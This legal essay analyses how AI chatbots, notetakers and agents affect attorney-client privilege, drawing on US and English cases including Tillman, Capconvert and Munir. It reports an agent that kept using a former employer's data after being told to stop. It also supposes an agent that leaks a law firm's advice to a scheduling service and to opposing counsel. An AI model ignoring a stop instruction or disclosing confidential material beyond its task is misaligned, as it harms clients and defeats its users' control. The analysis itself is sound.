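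These opinions are advisory, but some states are moving toward binding rules. At the request of the state supreme court, California's bar has drafted AI amendments to its rules of conduct (State Bar of California, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*). California has also enacted a statute on lawyers' use of generative AI, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *California's New AI Law* (2026) by Rev, a company that sells transcription services.

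### Why compliance does not settle privilege

A judge deciding a privilege claim can treat a bar opinion as evidence of what careful lawyers do. This evidence helps most when a disclosure was accidental. If a firm in a federal case gives the other side a privileged email because its AI review tool mislabeled it, records showing that the firm tested the tool and followed its bar's advice would be good evidence that it took the reasonable steps Rule 502 requires.

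The opinions can also help show that an expectation of confidentiality was reasonable. Under the official comments, lawyers should consider whether the law or a confidentiality agreement protects a communication, and a judge would want to know much the same. A lawyer who read the terms, chose a provider that could not reuse the text and recorded why can answer Judge Rakoff's criticism of Anthropic's policy much better than Heppner could.

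However, a lawyer can follow Opinion 512 exactly and make the privilege problem worse. Suppose the woman in the contract dispute signs a detailed consent form that lets her lawyer put their emails into a self-learning tool and warns that strangers might later see them. The form protects the lawyer from discipline, but the client's opponent could use it to show that she disclosed the emails voluntarily. The lawyer should therefore ask whether the tool is safe enough to preserve privilege before relying on a client's consent, a question Opinion 512 does not answer.

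A lawyer can also breach the duty without waiving the client's privilege. Washington's committee imagined Frank, a defense lawyer who pastes his client's name, their strategy, details of plea negotiations and their privileged messages into a public chatbot. It warned that he "may inadvertently waive the attorney-client privilege." But the privilege belongs to the client. Lawyers have implied authority to disclose some confidences while running a case, and prosecutors would argue that this authority covered Frank's disclosure. His client could reply that clients don't authorize lawyers to break professional rules, especially without being asked. That seems the better argument, though a judge who thought the lawyer's carelessness should bind the client could rule the other way.

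### When an AI notetaker joins the call

An AI notetaker records a conversation, transcribes it and writes a summary. Suppose one is running while the woman in the contract dispute talks to her lawyer by video. Unlike her chats with a chatbot, this conversation is plainly a communication between client and lawyer about legal advice. The opponent therefore has to argue that the notetaker kept the conversation from being confidential, or that someone later disclosed the recording.

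The audio of a recorded meeting normally goes to the notetaker company, which may pass the text to another AI company to write the summary. A vendor that must keep the audio secret and can't reuse it is in much the same position as a stenographer, and a court would probably accept it as a necessary agent or an ordinary service provider. Other vendors take much wider rights. The Associated Press found that some companies resell data from their notetaking tools or train AI models on meeting transcripts (*AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, ABC News, 2026). Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer in Atlanta, told the AP that he will not discuss anything substantive until the notetaker is off.

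A more ordinary danger is that some notetakers can email the summary to everyone on the calendar invitation. If a friend was invited but never joined the call, the friend would still receive the lawyer's advice in writing. The client could argue that the disclosure was accidental and ask the friend to delete the email.

The New York City Bar requires lawyers to tell clients and get their consent whenever an AI system records a call, even if the vendor deletes the audio after transcribing it. It treats secret recording as deception because people speak differently when they know that every word is being kept. Bars discouraged lawyers from recording clients long before AI, according to CLM, an organization for insurance claims and litigation professionals. Ezel explains that a clause in the engagement letter can provide the consent if the lawyer records routinely. That is more lenient than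 the ABA's position on boilerplate, but understanding that software will record a call is simpler than understanding how a later user of the tool might exploit the client's secrets.

Lawyers have less control when the client brings the notetaker. Clients were hearing that handwritten notes are old-fashioned and that they should buy software to transcribe every meeting, according to one lawyer who wrote to the ethics column that published the New York State Bar Association's *Talking to AI Could Talk You Out of Attorney-Client Privilege*. The city bar suggests that the lawyer ask the client not to record and warn her of the risk to privilege. It also suggests adding a term to the engagement letter that the client's transcript is not conclusive against the lawyer unless the client shares it promptly. That term may help the lawyer in a later dispute with the client, but it does not stop the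 client's opponent from demanding the transcript.

Some notetakers give no sign that they are present. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Granola, whose software allegedly captures sound from the user's microphone and speakers without adding a visible participant to the meeting. The complaint alleges that on some plans Granola uses anonymized meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, which the other people on the call can't do. A lawyer's own settings would not prevent this if the client were running such a tool.

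California's wiretap statute generally requires everyone on a confidential call to agree to the recording, but the client alone can waive her privilege. If she secretly records her lawyer with a consumer notetaker, the lawyer's lack of consent may give him a claim against her or the vendor, but it doesn't protect her privilege. If an outsider records both of them without their knowledge, she hasn't voluntarily disclosed anything. Under the federal wiretap statute, a privileged communication also keeps its privilege when it is intercepted, whether or not the interception was legal.

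A lawyer's handwritten note of an hour's call might read "client unsure about clause 9, try to settle." A transcript also contains the client's guesses, the lawyer's jokes and ten minutes about the client's new warehouse. Only some of that concerns legal advice, so if the other side demands the transcript, someone has to read all of it and redact the privileged parts. 2Civility, a publication of Illinois's commission on lawyers' professionalism, raises the concern that lawyers who know a machine is recording will be less willing to think aloud or admit weaknesses in a case. If the software mistakenly attributes the lawyer's doubts to the client, she may have to explain years later why she seems to have conceded the case. Such errors are one reason the city bar requires the lawyer to check each transcript.

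Recording is riskiest when a lawyer interviews a witness. A transcript reveals much less of the lawyer's thinking than the recollections that *Hickman* protected. Under Rule 26(b)(3)(C), witnesses can also demand their own earlier statements about the case, including a recording or a nearly verbatim transcript, without showing need, and can then give them to the other side. An AI notetaker can thus create a document that an opponent may be able to get by asking a friendly witness, while the lawyer's own notes would have stayed in the file.

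### The Delaware board transcripts

On August 28, 2026, Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many major American corporate disputes, decided a case in which AI transcripts of board meetings differed from the official minutes. Law.co published the opinion as *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Ryan Lane* (2026). ATG, an investment fund, wanted to replace the whole board of Empery Digital, a company that held Bitcoin. In February, Empery's board adopted a plan to discourage any stockholder from acquiring 12.5 percent or more of the shares. According to the minutes, the directors concluded that the plan would protect stockholders. In the AI transcript, the chairman, Ryan Lane, told them that it was "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position."

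In March the board rejected ATG's candidates because ATG had supposedly left out required information. A transcript of that meeting includes the remark that the rejection letter "threw [in] the kitchen sink." Will ruled that the directors had breached the company's bylaws and their duties to stockholders. The board lost mainly because the bylaws did not require the information it said was missing, and because it could have put its concerns to the stockholders instead of keeping ATG's candidates off the ballot. The transcripts were embarrassing but didn't decide the case.

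Attorney-client privilege was not at issue in the opinion. Sidley's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) notes that the transcripts were joint trial exhibits and that nothing in the opinion suggests either side challenged their reliability. The closest the case came to a privilege ruling was on August 4, when Will (2026), in *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Ryan Lane, et al*, refused to let ATG withhold the names of certain stockholders as secret business strategy. That dispute did not involve AI transcripts, so neither ruling supports an argument that AI transcription waives privilege.

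The case still shows how a privilege problem could arise. The day before the March meeting, Empery's finance chief had circulated draft rejection letters written by the company's lawyers. If directors discussed the lawyers' advice on those drafts, that part of the conversation was probably privileged. Conventional minutes can record that counsel advised the board without repeating the advice. With a transcript, the company would have to find each privileged passage and defend its redactions. The interpreters in *Kovel* usually left no written record, but according to Sidley, many live AI interpretation tools transcribe speech before translating it, so a multilingual board may create a record without asking for one.

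Deleting an awkward transcript is risky once a company expects a lawsuit. ATG's founder had messaged another investor about Empery on Signal with automatic deletion turned on, and Empery's directors asked Will to infer that the lost messages would have shown the two were working together. She didn't need to decide whether to draw that inference, because the directors would have lost even with it. Sidley advises companies to decide in advance which meetings AI may transcribe and how long to keep the transcripts.

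## Airbnb v. Tillman: an AI agent with access to files

Alan Tillman kept Airbnb's confidential documents in a folder on his own hard drive and let an AI agent read them there. On December 2, 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled that he had submitted the documents to an AI tool, in breach of a protective order. She did not rule on privilege, and the documents were Airbnb's, so Tillman had no privilege in them to lose. But courts deciding privilege claims will face much the same question of whether a user discloses a file just by letting an agent open it.

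### What Tillman told Airbnb

Airbnb sued Tillman over trademarks, and he represented himself. The parties agreed on a protective order, which the court entered on March 6, 2026. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that the order's AI clause applied to any party who "intends to submit" the other side's confidential material to an AI tool. That party had to "first certify in writing" that it could delete the material from the tool when the case ended, that no unauthorized person could access it, and that the tool was in a secure environment.

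Airbnb then produced marketing data, settlement agreements, an expert's report and other confidential documents. In April its lawyers reminded Tillman by email of the procedures he had to follow "before uploading" any of this to an AI tool, and he promised to comply. He later based his defense on the word "uploading," which the lawyers had used but the clause had not. At his deposition in July, he testified that he had relied on ChatGPT to write almost all his court papers. But he insisted that "[n]othing has been uploaded," because Airbnb's files were on his own drive. When the lawyers pressed him about the expert's report, he admitted using AI to examine it.

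In an email two weeks later, Tillman explained that he had set up a project in Codex, an OpenAI agent that runs as a desktop program, and had given it access to the folder for "litigation tasks." He said the ChatGPT account behind it had been at the Business level or higher throughout the case. He wrote that he could erase the folder and the outputs saved on his computer, but could not "independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems."

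That admission undercuts his defense, because OpenAI could not have retained or backed up anything that never left his drive. A desktop agent can open a file on the user's computer, but the model that processes the text usually runs on the provider's servers, so the text has to be sent there. Even if Tillman never dragged a file into a chat window, OpenAI very probably received the text of whatever Codex read.

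### Why access counted as submission

Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland had said at a conference in September that she could not, "under any read of the English language," believe that giving Codex access to all of Airbnb's confidential documents was not submitting them. Tillman asked her to rewrite the clause so that an AI program's "intentional selection, retrieval, indexing, or review" of a document would count as submission, even if the file stayed on the user's computer. Wieland thought this was unnecessary and pointed out that he had breached the clause even under his own definition, because his program had intentionally reviewed Airbnb's documents.

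Her remark at the conference went further than Tillman's definition. If access is enough, he submitted every confidential file in the folder when he gave Codex access to it. Under his definition, he submitted only the files that Codex selected, retrieved, indexed or reviewed. Robinson reads the order as adopting the broader view. Wieland could have found a breach under either view, because Tillman had admitted that the program examined the expert's report. The difference would matter in a case where an agent had access to many confidential files but opened only a few.

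The broader view makes sense for this clause because the clause required a certificate before any submission, and a user often can't predict which files an agent will open. If the duty arose only when the agent read a file, the user would usually be too late to comply.

Other courts have used wording that could lead to a different answer. Kilpatrick's *Protective Orders in the Age of Generative AI* quotes an order that a federal court in Washington State used in two criminal cases in 2025. Under that order, protected material may not be "loaded into" an AI tool if an outsider that hasn't agreed to the order retains rights to the data. Tillman could have argued more plausibly under this wording that he never loaded anything. A *Joint Stipulation and Protective Order* (2025) from a case about UCLA's medical school would have ruled out that argument, because it defines "disclose" to include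 making a document "available for access, viewing, or copying."

### What Wieland ordered and refused

Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using any AI-enabled program to access or review Airbnb's confidential material. He must move the files to where his AI tools can't access them, by deadlines between December 9 and December 31, and pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. Wieland refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings Tillman had drafted with it. Either side can still ask the district judge to review the order.

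In June, Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) listed the consequences of violating an AI clause as an open question. Wieland's answer was fairly mild, since Tillman can still use ChatGPT to draft his own arguments, which matters a great deal to someone without a lawyer. Tillman's breach was giving Codex access to Airbnb's documents without first certifying the safeguards. Robinson doesn't report that anyone leaked the documents or that OpenAI's staff read them.

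### How courts came to write AI clauses

The clause in *Tillman* began as an optional paragraph that the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas added to its form protective order at the end of 2025. The court's *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders* direct the parties to discuss whether either intends to put confidential information into an AI tool, and which tool. The optional paragraph requires a party that does so to "ensure" the same three safeguards that Tillman had to certify. The duty extends to the party's vendors and experts. The paragraph doesn't define "submits" or "secure environment."

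The parties in *Tillman* made their clause much easier to enforce, but harder to comply with, by requiring a certificate in advance. Airbnb only had to prove that Tillman had never certified that OpenAI's systems were safe, not that they were unsafe. But Tillman could not inspect OpenAI's backups, and a large law firm probably couldn't either. The clause in *Morgan* is more practical because a party can satisfy it by producing a contract with the right terms.

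Three weeks after the *Tillman* order, another Kansas magistrate judge extended limits on AI tools beyond confidential documents. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc.* (2026), people living within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City sued its past and present owners over toxic emissions. The protective order already limited confidential information to "closed" AI tools, meaning secure tools that would not train on it for others' benefit. The companies wanted the same limit on everything either side produced in discovery. They argued that an "open" tool learns from what users submit, which makes it "practically impossible" to retrieve a document that later turns out to be privileged.

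The residents replied that these fears were speculative and that the companies had offered no statement from a cybersecurity expert. They also pointed out that they could lawfully post the same nonconfidential documents on a public website. Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell sided with the companies on March 25. She thought widely available AI tools could make information public on a new scale, and she noted that the residents had never directly answered the point about retrieval.

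Her answer to the website comparison is unconvincing. A document on a public website is available to everyone at once, and its owner can't retrieve every copy either. The claim about retrieval is also too broad, because users can usually delete chats that a provider has not yet used for training. Mitchell's better reason was based on how discovery works. Companies hand over large amounts of irrelevant material along with what the other side needs, and they would redact or withhold more if an opponent could put all of it into a public chatbot. The material may also include a privileged email that the reviewers missed. She tied the ruling to the facts of this case, in which the companies were in a critical infrastructure industry and some were subject to European privacy law.

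In California, the defendants in *Litton v. Roblox*, a group of 28 related cases, asked a federal court to add AI terms to its model protective order. On May 27, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang refused because his standing order for civil cases already dealt with AI. That order requires parties who use AI to prepare court documents to comply with any protective order and with their other obligations, including those about privilege. They must also keep records that can prove compliance, such as all their prompts. In eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court*, Doug Austin objects that this is circular, since the standing order refers parties back to the protective order that the defendants wanted to improve.

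As Austin says, Kang's standing order doesn't specify which tools are safe. But it covers disclosure to, submission to, "or other interaction with" an AI tool, which describes an agent reading a local folder better than "upload" does. His record-keeping rule would also have helped in *Tillman*, where Airbnb learned how the agent worked gradually, from a deposition and later emails.

### What follows for privilege

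After *Tillman*, no one should be able to argue that a privileged document stays confidential simply because the file never left the user's computer. If an agent reads a lawyer's letter on a laptop and sends the text to a provider, the court has to ask what the provider may do with the text, just as it would if the client had pasted the letter into a chatbot.

Letting an agent read a document does not necessarily waive privilege. The Kansas form allows parties to submit confidential information to an AI tool if they meet the form's conditions, so the court that wrote it evidently thought the information could remain confidential. A lawyer using a secure enterprise tool can cite the form for that point, while her opponent can cite *Tillman* only to show that the tool received information.

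Courts should also be slower to treat access alone as disclosure when deciding privilege than when enforcing a protective order. Under a protective order, the document belongs to the other side, so it's reasonable to make the recipient check the safeguards before putting it at risk. Privilege depends on whether the client kept her own communications confidential. If an agent could have opened a lawyer's letter but never did, the provider has not received its contents. A company that gives cleaners the keys to its offices hasn't told them what is in the filing cabinets. Giving an agent far more access than it needs could still count against a client when she later has to show that she took reasonable care.

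The certificate in *Tillman* is also stricter than privilege requires. Clients keep their privilege in emails even though nobody can personally vouch for an email company's backups. A client who chooses a provider with suitable terms and settings has a good argument that she acted reasonably, even if she must take the provider's word for what happens on its servers.

### Whose act is an agent's act?

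Users may say that the agent, rather than they, disclosed the information. A California court rejected a similar excuse in *Capconvert v. Brown*. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, accused its former employee Benjamin Brown of using its confidential information to build a competing business. It obtained a temporary restraining order that barred Brown from using its information or any bots or AI agents he had developed, trained or prompted with it. The court later granted a preliminary injunction, as Tushnet (2026) notes in *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets*.

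Brown said he had told his agent to "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS," meaning its scheduled jobs. He admitted that it kept using Capconvert's data anyway, which he blamed on a "background process remaining alive." According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), the magistrate judge wrote on July 28 that Brown's distinction between his own actions and the agent's "rings hollow." Brown also called himself a mere layperson, but the judge found no indication that he had asked a technical expert whether his shutdown would work.

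The restraining order expressly covered bots, so the judge did not have to decide whether people are responsible for everything their agents do. The dispute was also about whether a party had obeyed a court order, and a party can generally be in civil contempt without meaning to disobey. Intention matters much more in waiver law. A court could accept that an agent's email counts as its user's and still find that the user sent it by accident.

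The Ninth Circuit also attributed an agent's actions to its user, but in that case the attribution helped the AI company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. A trial judge barred the Assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued.

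According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyze them and return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The judges wrote that however advanced the Assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

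People claiming privilege will want to quote that line, which closely resembles Judge Patti's remark about ChatGPT in *Warner*. But the judges were interpreting the word "whoever" in a statute about computer access, and stressed that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open other claims, including tort claims. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the court was predicting Amazon's chances on an early record. It also notes that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose provider contacted the website directly. The Ninth Circuit left the decision in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

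The facts are less helpful to privilege holders than the quotation. Perplexity received pictures of the user's screen, although it did not enter Amazon's computers. If a user had her lawyer's email open in the window the Assistant captured, Perplexity would have received that too. As in *Warner*, calling the software a tool does not settle whether the company behind it counts as a third party. That label also makes the user responsible for what the tool sends.

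### An agent that reads, passes on and sends

Suppose a customer is suing a shipping company in federal court, and the company's in-house lawyer asks an AI agent to arrange a settlement meeting. The agent runs on an enterprise service whose provider has promised confidentiality and may not train on the company's data. It can use her mailbox and calendar. In one email in the mailbox, the company's outside law firm advises that the main defense will probably fail and recommends settling before a hearing on May 12.

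#### The agent reads the law firm's email

While looking for dates, the agent opens the email, and the text goes to the AI provider. A court would probably treat the provider as a necessary agent or an ordinary service provider, so the email should stay privileged.

The lawyer acted voluntarily when she connected the mailbox, even though she didn't choose this particular email. If a judge considered the provider an outsider, the lawyer would struggle to call the disclosure inadvertent, because she set the agent up to read her mail. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), the rule on inadvertent disclosure, probably wouldn't apply anyway, because the company was using its own software and not disclosing anything in a federal proceeding. Her defense is therefore that the email remained confidential, and her main evidence is the provider's contract.

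#### The agent passes an extract to a scheduling service

The agent then asks an outside scheduling service to find a time and, to explain the urgency, includes the law firm's sentence about the weak defense. This discloses the sentence to a third party that may have its own terms and no contract with the shipping company. The service needed the dates and the attendees' names but not the legal advice, so it is hard to describe it as a necessary agent for receiving that sentence.

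Whether the disclosure was voluntary depends on what the lawyer authorized. If the agent showed her the message and she clicked "approve," she will have trouble calling it an accident, even if she didn't read it carefully. If she told the agent to share only dates, she has a good argument that she never chose to reveal the advice. *Capconvert* supports treating the message as hers, but it doesn't settle whether she meant to send that sentence.

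Rule 502(b) probably doesn't apply to this message either, because the scheduling company is outside the lawsuit and the lawyer wasn't responding to a discovery request. The older case law would then decide the matter. According to the advisory committee's note to Rule 502, a few courts found waiver only if the disclosure was intentional, a few found it after any disclosure, and most considered whether the party had been careless and slow to ask for the material back. The lawyer should therefore ask the scheduling company to delete the message as soon as she finds it. Even if she loses the privilege, the sentence probably remains work product, because the scheduling company is not the customer's ally and is unlikely to pass it on.

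#### The agent sends a summary to the opponent

Finally, the agent emails the customer's lawyers a list of dates and mistakenly attaches its own summary of the law firm's email. The adversary now has the advice, which endangers both privilege and work-product protection. Privilege protects the substance of the advice as well as its exact words, so it makes no difference that the agent sent only a summary.

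The company's AI agent sent the email on its behalf, but the disclosure of the summary was inadvertent because the lawyer meant to send dates. Rule 502(b) is more likely to apply here because the parties' lawyers were corresponding about a pending federal case. The customer could still argue that an email arranging settlement talks is not a disclosure "made in" the proceeding. If the judge agreed, the older case law would govern this disclosure too.

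If the rule applies, the company must show that it took reasonable precautions and promptly corrected the disclosure. Its case is strong if the agent could not send anything outside the company without a person's approval and someone had tested that control. Its case is weak if the lawyer let the agent read her whole mailbox and email anyone. After *Capconvert*, a general assurance that the agent was supposed to act properly won't be enough. The company should be ready to produce the agent's settings and logs, with a witness who understands them.

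The lawyer also has to notice the mistake. An agent can send an email overnight, and a judge may ask why nobody checked its sent messages the next day. Under the ABA's Model Rule 4.4(b), the customer's lawyers must promptly notify the sender if they know or should know that the summary was sent to them by accident. If they have already put it into an AI tool that trains on users' text, they may be unable to retrieve it fully, which was the companies' concern in *Jeffries*.

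A court order could spare the company most of this argument. An optional paragraph in the Kansas form, which invokes Rule 502(d), provides that disclosing privileged material, "[w]hether inadvertent or otherwise," does not waive the protection. The company would then not have to prove that it supervised the agent well. It would still have to persuade the judge that the email was connected with the lawsuit, but it probably could, since the email was a message to opposing counsel about settling the case. The paragraph is less certain to cover the scheduling service, because the scheduling company isn't a party to the case. The paragraph is written mainly for documents that one party gives another, and it requires "[a]ny party" that receives one to return it on request.

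## Munir v. Home Secretary: open and closed tools in English law

In November 2025, three British immigration judges wrote that putting client documents into an "open source" AI tool such as ChatGPT waives legal privilege, while a "closed source" tool such as Microsoft Copilot avoids that risk. They were dealing with advisers who had cited nonexistent cases, and nobody had asked them to rule on privilege. English lawyers and regulators have since repeated the warning. The warning describes ChatGPT inaccurately and leaves out an English rule on sharing privileged documents that is more lenient than the American one.

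### How a hearing about false citations reached privilege

English lawyers use the name *Munir* for the Upper Tribunal's decision in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which decided two cases together. Munir was the applicant in the second case. The remark about privilege comes from the first, whose appellant is identified only by the initials UK. In both cases, the judges were considering whether to report a legal adviser to a regulator.

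UK's adviser, Tahir Mohammed of TMF Immigration Lawyers, had cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal case called *Horleston*. The citation he gave belongs to an equal pay dispute. Mohammed first blamed human error and said his firm used AI only for administrative tasks such as summarizing decision letters. He later accepted that AI had probably invented the case, and guessed that he had clicked on Google's "AI Mode" by accident. He reported himself to his regulators the day before the hearing, so the judges told him at the start that they would not report him.

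They then questioned him, hoping to give guidance to others. Mohammed said he had put his draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them. These emails explained decisions by the Home Office (the ministry responsible for immigration). He had also uploaded the Home Office's letters for ChatGPT to summarize.

The judges observed that putting confidential material into an open AI tool "is to place this information on the internet in the public domain," which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. They said a lawyer who had done this should tell the regulator and would be advised to consult the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. They recommended closed tools such as Copilot for summaries. The judgment's conclusions and headnote repeat the warning but omit the sentence about Copilot, so someone who reads only the headnote won't learn of the alternative.

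The remark was not necessary to either decision. The judges had settled Mohammed's case before they heard about ChatGPT, and they referred Munir's solicitor to his regulator for false citations and poor supervision. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that nobody had asked the tribunal to rule that any particular document had lost privilege, and that the tribunal's decisions are persuasive in the High Court but not binding. Another firm, Carter Camerons, overstates the decision's importance by calling it a "test case."

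If someone had claimed privilege, the judges would have had to separate the two kinds of document. A Home Office decision letter contains private information about the client, but it was never privileged because the Home Office, the client's opponent, wrote it. Mohammed's emails explaining the decisions have a much better claim, though it is still open to argument. English privilege for legal advice depends on the adviser being a lawyer, and TMF was a firm of immigration advisers, but Mohammed was also a qualified solicitor, which would help.

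### What "open source" and "closed source" mean here

ChatGPT is not open source, because its developer does not publish the code for others to use and change. Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* points out that the tools the tribunal had in mind are proprietary services that run on the provider's computers. The judges seem to have meant "publicly available," but the fact that anyone can sign up for an email account does not make the emails public.

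A prompt to ChatGPT goes to OpenAI, but other people can't find it on the internet unless the user shares it, for instance through a public link. The small risk that a model will later repeat part of the prompt doesn't make it public either.

The tribunal may have taken its wording from guidance, first issued in 2023, in which the judiciary of England and Wales told judges to treat anything they typed into a public chatbot as if they had published it to the world. That is sensible advice for a judge with a confidential file, but it doesn't establish where the text goes.

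The Copilot example creates a further problem because, as Goodwin (2026) observes, the same tool may come in public and enterprise versions. The Law Gazette reasonably reads the tribunal as contrasting free ChatGPT with private instances of Copilot, but the judges did not use the words "free" or "private." The table shows what happens if a lawyer takes the judges' labels literally.

| Tool | The tribunal's label, read literally | Who receives the text, and on what terms |
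|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer account | Open | OpenAI, which may train on it unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT, enterprise account | Open | OpenAI, typically under a duty of confidentiality and without training |
| Copilot, consumer account | Closed | Microsoft, which in 2025 let users opt out of training |
| Copilot, business account | Closed | Microsoft, which promises not to train its general models on it without permission |
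| Open-source model on a law firm's own servers | Open | No outside company |

A lawyer who followed the labels would avoid the last tool, even though it is the most private of the five, and might put a client's file into a consumer Copilot account. The judges were right that some tools are much safer than others, but a product's name and whether its code is public are poor guides to which ones are safer.

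The barrister Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, argues that the difference between open and closed tools lies in the contract. Even enterprise Copilot processes a law firm's documents on outside computers, so the firm's protection is Microsoft's promise about what it will do with those documents. Fields concludes that the tribunal was "right by accident" about Copilot, because it never examined that promise.

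Fields also rejects the defense that a chatbot turns text into lists of numbers that nobody can read. Researchers at Cornell have reconstructed sensitive content from such lists, including names and financial details in corporate emails and medical records. The defense fails for most chatbots anyway, because the service usually stores the conversation as ordinary text too, which is why users can reopen old chats.

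### What English law protects

English legal professional privilege has two branches. **Legal advice privilege** protects confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. **Litigation privilege** also covers communications with third parties. Under the House of Lords' decision in *Three Rivers* (2004), it applies only if adversarial litigation is under way or reasonably in prospect and the communication is made for the sole or dominant purpose of conducting that litigation. In *Waugh v. British Railways Board* (1980), a widow obtained the railway's internal report on the collision that killed her husband because preparing for her claim was only one of two equally important reasons for writing it.

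Legal advice privilege rarely covers communications with third parties. In *R (Prudential) v. Special Commissioners of Income Tax* (2013), the UK Supreme Court refused to extend it to tax advice from accountants, even though the same advice from a lawyer would have been covered. England also has no direct equivalent of *Kovel*. In *Wheeler v. Le Marchant* (1881), the Court of Appeal refused to protect a surveyor's letters to a client's solicitors because nobody was contemplating litigation when he wrote them. Privilege is more likely to cover messages that a third party merely carries or translates between client and lawyer, and a lawyer's AI provider would want to be compared to that kind of third party.

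English law is more generous than American law about disclosure. A communication must be confidential to be privileged, but a client can show it to a few people in confidence and still withhold it from everyone else. The Court of Appeal applied this rule in *Gotha City v. Sotheby's* (1998), approving a textbook's example of someone who shows a privileged document to six friends. That person could not claim privilege against any of the friends but could still claim it against everyone else. In most American courts, showing the document to even one friend would probably waive the privilege.

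The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, took a similar approach in a New Zealand case, *B v. Auckland District Law Society* (2003). A law firm had given privileged documents to the lawyer investigating complaints against it, on the understanding that it was not waiving privilege generally. The Privy Council held that the firm had kept its privilege.

### Applying those rules to a chatbot

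If the woman in the contract dispute were in England, the legal advice in her lawyer's email would be privileged when she received it. Pasting it into ChatGPT would disclose it to OpenAI, but not to her opponent. *Munir* would help the opponent only if a court accepted that she had published the email by pasting it. If the court instead relied on a more accurate account of the technology, it would have to decide whether OpenAI received the email in confidence.

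An enterprise contract normally settles that question in her favor. With a consumer account the answer is uncertain because the company has promised much less secrecy, though data protection law also limits what it may do with personal information. The tribunal sent careless lawyers to the regulator that enforces that law, which is hard to reconcile with its own view that the information is already public.

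Fields proposes that a lawyer should not upload a confidential document if the provider reserves the right to let a human see it. That is a safe rule for barristers but too strict as a test for privilege. Privilege survives when a lawyer uses an outside copying service, and it should also survive when an AI company's employee reads a flagged chat under an equally strict duty of secrecy. The provider's right to reuse the text or pass it on matters more than its right to let a human see it.

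Privilege belongs to the client, and Mohammed's clients did not know what he had done with their emails. In *Lord Ashburton v. Pape* (1913), the Court of Appeal stopped a man from using copies of privileged letters that he had improperly obtained from a solicitor's clerk. The case shows that English courts can still protect a client after a breach of confidence, so the tribunal needed to explain why a lawyer's breach should automatically count as a waiver.

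Legal advice privilege would not cover the woman's own questions to the chatbot, because *Prudential* confines it to advice from lawyers. Litigation privilege may protect them if she asked them mainly to conduct the dispute. That privilege requires confidentiality, though not a lawyer's involvement, so a consumer tool's terms could still defeat her claim.

### What judges and regulators did with the remark

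Sir Colin Birss, then Chancellor of the High Court, discussed *Munir* on April 22, 2026 in a speech titled *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). He had asked ChatGPT whether he could sue a builder who broke his window. It explained negligence and contract law, described the small claims process and offered a more precise view if he gave it more details. Birss said privilege would cover the same exchange with a lawyer. He took no position on whether courts should extend privilege to AI, but said anyone who wanted that would have to address *Prudential*. When courts in the 1980s declined to extend privilege to patent agents, Parliament extended it by statute.

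Birss quoted the tribunal's warning but used the terms "public" and "secure," which are more accurate than the tribunal's. He thought that even if the law recognized AI advice, privilege would not seem to attach to chats with public systems, because those chats do not appear confidential. But he allowed that there "may be more to be said about the precise factual position." He did not consider litigation privilege, which does not depend on treating the chatbot as a lawyer.

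In a speech, Birss found it hard to see how a lawyer's use of a secure system to help advise a client could affect the client's privilege, since lawyers have always consulted textbooks. The comparison is imperfect because consulting a textbook doesn't involve disclosing the client's secrets, but requiring the system to be secure deals with most of that difference. The speech isn't binding, but Birss is the incoming Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

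The professional bodies have been less careful with the remark. Fields reports that the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, both cite the warning in their material on AI. In its May 2026 guidance, the Board said free tools like ChatGPT will generally be unsuitable for legal work (Legal Cheek, *Hands off ChatGPT*, 2026). "Free" is a better guide than "open source," though a cheap paid subscription may have the same data terms. The Board also told barristers to approach AI agents with "absolute caution" (Taddia, *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns*, 2026).

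The Bar Council's *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), from the body that represents barristers, dates from the same month as the tribunal's decision, which became public only the following February. It mentions that Copilot also uses OpenAI's technology, which makes it difficult to treat ChatGPT and Copilot as opposites based on how they work.

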